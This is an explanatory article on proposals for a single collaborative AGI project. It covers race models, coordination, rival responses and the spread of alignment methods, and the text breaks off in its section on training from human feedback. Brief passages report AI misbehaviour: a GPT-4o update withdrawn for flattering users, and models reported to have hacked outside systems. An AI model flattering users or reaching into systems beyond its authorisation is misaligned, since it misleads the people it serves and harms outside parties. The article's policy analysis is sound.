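# A Single Collaborative Project to Build AGI: Feasibility, Precedents and the Adoption of Alignment Methods

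## What would a single AGI project be, and how does it differ from what exists now?

A single artificial general intelligence (AGI) project would be one organisation, or one formal joint undertaking, that does all of the most advanced AI development within a country, a bloc of allies or the whole world. No such project exists. Several companies in the United States and China now compete to build the most capable AI systems. Since at least 2014, philosophers, policy researchers and campaigners have suggested that one body should do this work instead, usually because they think competitors have reasons to skimp on safety that a lone developer would not have.

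### The basic terms

AGI means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people can do, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quotes a looser one, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, requires AGI to do essentially all such tasks, and to do them more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The choice of definition would have legal consequences, because Forethought's draft treaty gives countries at most five years from the arrival of AGI to replace their interim arrangements with permanent ones. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI has arrived.

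Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Many advocates of a single project expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AI would by then be doing the research that improves AI. They call this feedback an intelligence explosion.

Training a model produces its weights, which the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes as just a list of numbers in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay that proposes merging the frontier AI efforts into one project. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without paying to train it. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these are called open-weight models.

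Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An alignment method is a technique for training a model to be aligned, or for testing or inspecting it to find out whether it is. Examples include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and studying its internal computations for signs of deception, but nobody has a complete set of methods that works.

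The alignment tax is whatever money, time or capability a developer gives up to use an alignment method. Hausenloy and colleagues call it a "safety tax" and give the example of connecting an AI system directly to the internet and giving it more computing power. Both steps make the system more capable and easier to sell, so a cautious developer that holds back on either will lose ground to a less cautious one. The size of the tax varies by method, and for some methods it may not always be above zero.

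### The field in late 2026

A frontier developer is one of the few organisations that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. An August 2026 overview for Chinese readers, TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four people in power, four fates"), lists four American giants: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, with equal model scores and valuations above a trillion dollars each.

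According to the State of AI Report, the Chinese developers closest to the frontier are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (or Z.ai, which makes the GLM models). The research group Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Spending by the leading companies is also rising fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

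Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones roughly indicates the American companies' lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

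Other measurements come out longer:

| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK government's AI institute, cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
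| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The cyber figures come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The spread in the last two rows is the most informative. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found the gap nearly twice as wide where the questions were secret, probably in part because developers can train towards public questions, knowingly or not. Raschka's estimate of three months is therefore likely to be low, especially since, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything.

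Even so, the leads are short, and a model some months behind can still do a lot. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The followers may owe part of their speed to copying. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

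This limits what a merger could do. Even if every American frontier developer joined one project tomorrow, it would still have rivals between three and ten months behind, and some of those rivals' models would already be on other people's computers.

### Three questions that sort the proposals

"Single project" covers arrangements that have little in common, and it helps to ask three things about each.

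The first question is who belongs to the project. Its members could be one company, one state, a coalition or the whole world, and it is "single" only within that membership. If every Western developer merged into one project, for example, there would still be at least one other project elsewhere. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that such a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies but could either intensify or ease the race with China.

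A project is exclusive if its members forbid frontier development outside it. Proposals for such a ban usually set the threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ in 2023. Forethought's 2026 draft treaty starts at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. A project could also have a monopoly without a ban. Brundage relies on a lead large enough that a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether.

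Finally, a single project could arise in four ways. Companies could merge voluntarily, a state could take them over, governments could sign a treaty, or one project could pull far ahead of the rest without anyone's agreement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that, if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could gain so much more power than everyone else that it becomes a world government in practice.

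| Proposal or scenario | Who belongs | Development outside | How it would come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The world, through member states | Members ban it above a compute threshold | Treaty |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | A US-led coalition, open to others | Members ban it; countries that defy the limit lose AI-related trade | Treaty |
| Brundage's "CERN for AI" | A growing coalition of companies and countries | The outline contains no ban and relies on a large lead | Voluntary merger |
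| "Manhattan Project for AI" | One state, the United States | The label leaves this open | State takeover or state-led merger |
| One developer pulls far ahead | One company or one state | Rivals may carry on but cannot keep up | A lead that keeps growing |

An argument that applies to one row of this table may not apply to another. A world project under a treaty would have no foreign rival to outrun, whereas an American project might exist to outrun one. Forethought's 2024 note guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Its 2026 note tentatively favours an international project with a monopoly on AGI, provided that no single country ends up in control of superintelligence. One can hold both views, but only by specifying which single project each is about.

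### Laboratories, regulators and pauses

A single AGI project is harder to define because the label "CERN for AI" refers to several different proposals. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to share equipment none of them could afford alone. Brundage uses the label for a body that would become the leading developer of advanced AI. An essay from the policy institute Chatham House uses it mostly for a shared safety laboratory that would produce tests, auditing tools and research. That laboratory would be unlikely to control the most capable systems and would have to ask companies for access to theirs. After OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos used the label more broadly in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), which calls on scientists to build an institutional response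 to AI's arrival in research.

A shared laboratory and a single developer differ greatly in how their alignment methods get adopted. A single developer that invents a method can put it into its own next model. If a shared laboratory invents one and publishes it, OpenAI, Moonshot and the other developers each still have to decide whether to use it.

Brundage points out that "Manhattan Project for AI" could also refer to various things. The original Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and Forethought cites such a project for AI as one way of centralising Western AGI development. But a government could spend on a wartime scale and leave every private developer in business, which would add one more competitor.

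A regulator also leaves many developers in place and sets rules for them. Some of the companies are trying to create their own. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, following a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports that the White House has been planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Bodies of this kind could require every developer to use a given alignment method, which would achieve some of the aims of a single project.

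A pause stops or slows development without assigning the work to anyone. In August 2026 Siegler saw something like a lull at the frontier, with no formal agreement behind it. An exclusive single project also amounts to a pause for everyone outside it. The MAGIC proposal explicitly pairs its one laboratory with a worldwide moratorium on other advanced AI development.

### From Bostrom to the present

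The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early and influential version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book's passage on collaboration, explains the argument. If several projects are close to building AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, each has a reason to sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning, and collaboration would remove that reason. Bostrom also expected collaboration to slow progress, reduce the damage from conflict, spread ideas about safety and share the benefits more fairly. However, an international project might need security so strict that it would be nearly infeasible, including almost complete isolation from the outside world.

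Bostrom also thought that countries would agree most easily while none of them knew who stood to gain, but that few people would consider the matter important at that stage. As a stopgap, he proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

The same guide includes a comment by Brundage, who thought the arms-race model was probably too simple. Brundage wrote that customers might reward careful companies and that safety and capability might support each other. Brundage later proposed a merger anyway, but admitted to being unsure that it was the right plan overall.

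Concrete designs appeared in 2023 with MAGIC, which *Taking control* (2023) included in a wider programme against extinction risk. Under this plan, a global cap on computing power would let the single project do its research without racing. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly left aside whether the plan was politically feasible, and that omission has shaped later work. Brundage thought the biggest obstacle to support was the lack of a detailed plan that fitted the incentives of companies and countries, and Forethought's 2026 design puts political feasibility first among its requirements. To achieve it, the design makes the project much less equal, with the United States deciding most questions. Forethought has said that it does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

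Two claims recur in these proposals. The first is that a single project would race less. With no rival close behind, it could slow down when its models became dangerous, and Forethought thinks even a few months' pause during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. The second, which authors tend to assume more than argue, is that a single project would make it easier to get alignment methods adopted. Today the inventor of a method has to convince every frontier developer, each of which weighs the alignment tax against its competitors' next release. A single project would leave only one developer to convince. Brundage makes a related point, that the best safety engineer currently helps only one project, which may not even be the one with the most capable models. But a developer with ample time could still reject a good method, and a single project would have no competitor to pressure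 it to reconsider.

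## Would having one developer reduce the pressure to cut corners?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal version of the idea that a single project would race less. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model is small enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see how much its results depend on its assumptions.

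### The race model

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

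Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then win the race and expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

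So the leader can raise safety only to Δ/*e*, or to total safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is halved, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the *n* capabilities divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1). With an enmity of 1, the leader's average safety is also 1/(*n* + 1). The average risk of disaster is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

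Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's. With the same range of capabilities, their formulas give these average risks:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
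| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every case when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands among *n* teams has a 1-in-*n* chance of winning whatever happens, so each cut in safety endangers a win it might have had anyway. A team that can see a rival just behind it has a clear reason to cut safety. The risk also depends on how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When everyone's capability is public, doubling the range of capabilities has the same effect as halving the enmity between teams. But according to the paper, the technology largely determines that range, so policymakers can do little to change it.

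### A lone team is safe by assumption

None of these formulas covers the case of one team, but the result follows from the set-up. A single team wins whatever it does, so its payoff is just *s* and it chooses total safety. Going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, and going from two to one lowers it to zero.

Most of the case for a single project would rest on that last drop, which the model assumes. In the model, any team can choose total safety, and the only downside is falling behind in the race. Actual developers don't have that option while alignment methods remain incomplete. A lone developer could also be overconfident, impatient for the benefits, or under orders to deliver by a certain date. The model leaves all of this out, because a team's only reason to take a risk is that another team might win.

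The model also simplifies in other ways. Teams choose once and cannot watch each other and respond. Only the winner's AI can go wrong. A disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest rival, which is a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction. Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes several of these assumptions.

### Making safety take time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the takeoff period, the stretch between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research. Safety knowledge builds up each month, so a lab that advances more slowly knows more about controlling its models when they reach a given level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every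 lab's stake.

A lab in this model has two reasons to go faster than is good for the group. Arriving early improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only a share of the danger it adds. Gan expresses the combined effect as the smallest cut in accumulated hazard that makes one more month of delay worthwhile. For each of three racing labs, that cut is 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everybody, it is 0.25 points. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference.

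| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 69 months | 6% |

With only one lab in Gan's equation, the hurdle falls to 0.25 points, the same as under the common rule, so the lab would choose the 69 months. It would still run a 6% risk, because some danger remains while it builds up safety knowledge. This is a more believable picture of a single developer than the perfectly safe team of 2013, but it requires extreme restraint. The lab would put only 0.06% of its compute into capability research for most of six years, which is hard to distinguish from a pause.

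The 47% row matters more for most real proposals. A merged American project could not take 69 months, because its rivals are an estimated three to ten months behind. Even with a year to spare, longer than any of those estimates, its best outcome in Gan's model would be only slightly safer than two labs racing.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of a head start so that three labs race at the assumed speed. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points rather than 69.

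Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of developers by a different argument. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. But the paper also finds merit in adding a developer rather than merging the existing ones, if the new developer is a public project that competes with the private firms and puts safety before speed, because its caution could make caution worthwhile for them too.

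### Restraint without a merger

If rivals could slow down together while remaining separate, a single project would be less necessary. Whether they could do so depends largely on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that losing control is no worse than losing the race. In its model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and be safe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other does not. Between these thresholds, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do so. If the loser also benefits from the winner's AI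 (a winner's advantage of 0.7 rather than 1), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Those thresholds are fairly low for an event that might include extinction, which suggests that governments' beliefs about the danger matter more than the structure of the game. Uneven races are a harder case. In a scenario Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader is frightened enough to pause, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

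*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe that would hit everyone cancels out of each racer's decision, because waiting gives no protection against the other side's mistakes. The disagreement is over whether one side's restraint changes the odds of catastrophe. Holding back lowers the risk considerably if it makes a careful developer more likely to get there first or the rival more likely to hold back too, but not if a reckless rival will build the system regardless.

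Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model when rivals would hold back. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk disaster. When the hazard is low, both race. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. In the middle range, either pattern can hold, depending on the firms' expectations.

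Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm whose progress stays hidden until release can build a larger lead before the other can respond. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous. The teams in that model made one choice and could not respond to each other, whereas frontier developers release systems every few months and watch one another closely. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption therefore seems more realistic, at least while the developers' best internal systems stay close to what they have released.

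A little experimental evidence supplements the mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their unsafe choices stemmed from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not from a taste for risk alone. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making on a company's board, but the finding suggests that replacing reckless managers with careful ones would not remove the pressure.

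### What one developer gains by slowing alone

Gan also considers a case where one of three racing labs slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two respond as they like. The other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Whether rivals slow down when one lab does depends on how many labs there are. When the race is nearly even, rivals follow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as large as the stake each lab keeps without winning, where *N* is the number of labs. With five labs the prize has to be more than fifteen times the stake, with three it has to be more than three times, and with two any prize is enough. Having fewer developers would therefore make rivals more likely to follow a lab that slows down, even if more than one developer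 remained.

Parekh reports that in November 2026 Anthropic tried slowing down alone, delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

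Competitors do not explain the whole shortfall, because Anthropic continued its research during the six weeks. Even a developer with no rivals would gain little from moving one training run while its researchers carried on. Other measures do better in the same group's modelling. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. If it kept that promise throughout the takeoff, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

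A much longer delay would require limiting research itself, and at more than one company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having auditors check how AI companies divide up their compute and using a 15% cap to shift it away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they don't think is enough.

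Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which complicates the usual story that slowing down is commercially ruinous. Investors may just have judged that the delay would cost the company very little.

### Developers who want to race

In all of these models, developers would prefer to go slower if the others did too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues that many real developers don't want to slow down. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says that some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them for a chance at the most successful business in history. If Anthropic withdrew, Karnofsky says, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. In Karnofsky's view, even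 if everyone with similar worries left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would pick up the investment and much of the talent.

Karnofsky has an obvious interest here, since he works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, but the argument is still serious. It raises two problems for single-project proposals. First, a voluntary merger appeals to developers who feel trapped in a race, so the developers it most needs, those who enjoy racing, would stay out. Second, if the people running the single project did not believe in the risks, removing their competitors would not make them careful, because they would not want to slow down.

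Events since the interview count partly against Karnofsky's argument. Fudenberg and Koh record that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support. That looks more like a coordination problem than Karnofsky allowed. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such calls may be partly self-interested, since common limits also relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. But voicing support did not commit any of them to slowing down. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan observes, sets no limit on speed.

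Karnofsky's objection does not rule out compulsion. In the same interview, he says that high assurance of safety would require getting out of the race, with everyone complying with the same rules. A government could impose those rules on several companies or force them to merge, whether or not they wanted to slow down.

### Competition inside the project, and rules instead of it

A merger might not end racing even among the people it brings together. Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western project points out that teams within it could still race each other, perhaps for compute or over whose design becomes the next model.

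The 2013 model gives a rough idea of how much a merger would help, if we treat it as reducing the enmity between teams rather than their number. Five teams with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5 run a 67% risk, the same as two teams at full enmity. At an enmity of 0.1, when each team hardly minds if another succeeds first, the risk is still 22%. In practice, though, a single project has a director who can refuse to train any team's model, whereas the teams in the 2013 model answer to nobody. The gain from merging therefore depends on the director being both authorized and willing to refuse.

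A regulator could also refuse to let developers cut corners. Forethought thinks it is fairly feasible to regulate away the worst effects of racing between Western companies. It also expects competition to improve safety in some respects, as Amodei argues from Anthropic's experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A single project might therefore reduce racing only a little compared with a well-regulated industry.

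Whether rules could replace a merger depends on what they cover. Gan tests a rule that raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute without limiting its speed. The labs respond by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. If the labs also keep to a common pace, the same share of compute for safety lowers the risk to 4%. If Gan is roughly right, audits and safety budgets cannot replace a merger, but a binding limit on speed could provide much of its benefit while leaving the companies separate.

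### How China might respond

How an American merger would affect the race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead, which corresponds to Δ in the 2013 model. Forethought notes the slightly paradoxical result that speeding up now could mean less racing later, because a longer lead leaves more time to pause. Pooling all of the West's compute might lengthen the lead.

Forethought lists several ways a single project might fail to reduce the pressure to cut corners. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might respond by centralising its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, which would leave the American lead unchanged or smaller. China might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or put more effort into stealing its model weights. And if politicians had sold the merger to the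 public as the way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the critical moment, however long the lead. Forethought's best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify.

The guess fits a more general argument in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. People who want their country to race tend to treat the other side's speed as fixed. But if the other side is responding to their country's racing, that racing has created part of the threat they want to escape. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

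*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy from and worse algorithms to steal. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on American progress, a single American project could pause for longer than its measured lead implies. How much they depend on it is uncertain. Lifland still thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead allows without an agreement with China.

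### Sabotage and pre-emptive attack

Rivals could also try to stop the project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two assumptions that usually motivate a national race to superintelligence are also reasons against one. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the finished system might be able to disable its nuclear deterrent. The rival would then have a strong reason to act before the project succeeded.

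Katzke and Futerman suggest that such a rival could stop short of all-out war and launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not escalate. They see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of such an attack: its rivals might not realise what was at stake, the state might keep the project secret, or its rivals might believe they could win the race. The first contradicts the assumptions, and the second is probably impossible at the scale required. The third means the race is close, so the project no longer has the comfortable lead that was supposed to let it slow down.

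The argument depends on the assumption that AI would give a decisive advantage. If AI's military benefits came gradually, rivals could keep pace and would have less reason to strike, but the United States would also have less reason to mount a national race. Katzke and Futerman show that anyone who uses the decisive advantage to justify the project must also account for it when estimating how others will react.

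According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) outlines how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Each state would hold back because it expected to be attacked otherwise. A merged national project might strain this arrangement, since it would show rivals exactly when a state had decided to try to take the lead and where to attack.

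Katzke and Futerman prefer verification. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure the other was doing the same. They argue that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Making that distinction looks harder in 2026 than it did in 2024, because the leading developers are commercial companies and the chips that serve their customers can also train the next model. Inspectors would need to know both where the chips were and what they were doing. Larsen and Dean's compute audits would collect that information.

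## How do alignment methods come into use when there are many developers?

A developer that wants to be safer has to choose particular methods, many of them invented elsewhere, and get them working on its own models. The race models leave this out by treating safety as a level that each developer sets. Because a catastrophe at one developer could harm everybody, a method protects the world fully only if every frontier developer uses it. If eight developers each had a 90% chance of adopting a method and decided independently, there would be a 43% chance that all eight would adopt it. But developers copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and the real odds depend a lot on how methods spread between companies.

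### From invention to use

A method's inventor first has to publish or otherwise share it. Companies publish a good deal of alignment research, but the details that make a method work on a frontier model can also reveal how a company trains its models, which it would rather keep from competitors.

The method then has to fit the developer's systems. Outside researchers usually can't see how a company trains its models, so they have to guess what would help. Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* partly because its alignment team often meets researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but struggle to find work that developers could use. A method that works on a small open-weight model may also fail on a much larger one, so someone inside the company has to spend time testing it.

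Even when a method fits, its benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks, and the developer has to apply it properly. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how to promote alignment in the public interest, recommends external auditors partly because serious alignment problems can be hard to detect. It also recommends that developers tell each other whether a method will keep working as models become more capable, and that they keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release.

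OpenAI needed that last ability in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the updated model flattered users excessively. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and it later concluded that these had weakened the part of the signal that limited flattery. Some testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the measured results looked good.

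*Safeguarding the Safeguards* also warns of a "dangerous valley", in which a partly successful method makes matters worse. A developer might never release a model that misbehaves openly, but might well release one that behaves well enough to sell and still carries more risk than society would accept. The paper's remedies include licences that let a regulator block a release and limits on how many actors can deploy AI on their own authority.

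Finally, developers have to keep using a method under pressure. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Pressure can also have an effect outside formal policy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

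### The alignment tax and coordination

Theorists have studied the burden of using an alignment method more than any of the other steps. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, argues that the size of this burden, known as the alignment tax, determines how much coordination the world needs. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, he asks for methods that are secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's surroundings, and a scalable one keeps working as the underlying models improve. A competitive method imposes minimal overhead, performance penalties or restrictions compared with building an unaligned AI.

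In a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system, so it has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none.

Christiano concludes that between these extremes, developers can't use uncompetitive alignment methods unilaterally, because the most efficient systems would then come from whoever was willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Someone would have to get every developer to use the methods. A government could do this at home by regulation, which is already difficult, but a country that handicapped its own industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one, so governments would also have to agree with each other. The less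 competitive the methods are, the more each party gains by breaking the agreement, and the harder the agreement is to reach.

According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano sees two ways forward: getting developers to bear the tax, or reducing it through technical work. A single project is mostly a way of doing the first.

A developer with a lead can adopt an alignment method that slows its work somewhat and still stay ahead. Christiano has suggested that if the leading developers are willing to invest in safety, the world could survive methods that delay them by roughly the size of their lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and needs a year to build its next model. A method that makes the work take 10% longer delays it by about five weeks, so it stays ahead. If the method makes the work take 50% longer, the delay is six months and the developer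 loses its lead. By Parekh's account, Anthropic and OpenAI have equal model scores, so neither has much room to adopt a method that slows its work if the other does not, even if both could do so and stay ahead of the Chinese companies.

Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that the situation would still look nerve-wracking even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort, because so many different players could try to build one without the extra 10%. Christiano's argument about leads concerns the developers who are ahead, whereas Karnofsky worries about the least careful developer that can build a dangerous system. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on whether careful leaders could contain the damage that a careless follower might do. A method that takes little extra effort can also go unused for reasons other than competition, for instance because a developer doubts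 that it works or doesn't think the problem is real.

### How training from human feedback spread

The best example of a widely adopted alignment method is training from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, over many such pairs. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

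In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) extended the method into a plan for aligning much more capable systems. Under this plan, models trained by the method would help people evaluate the next models, because some tasks are too complex for people to judge unaided.

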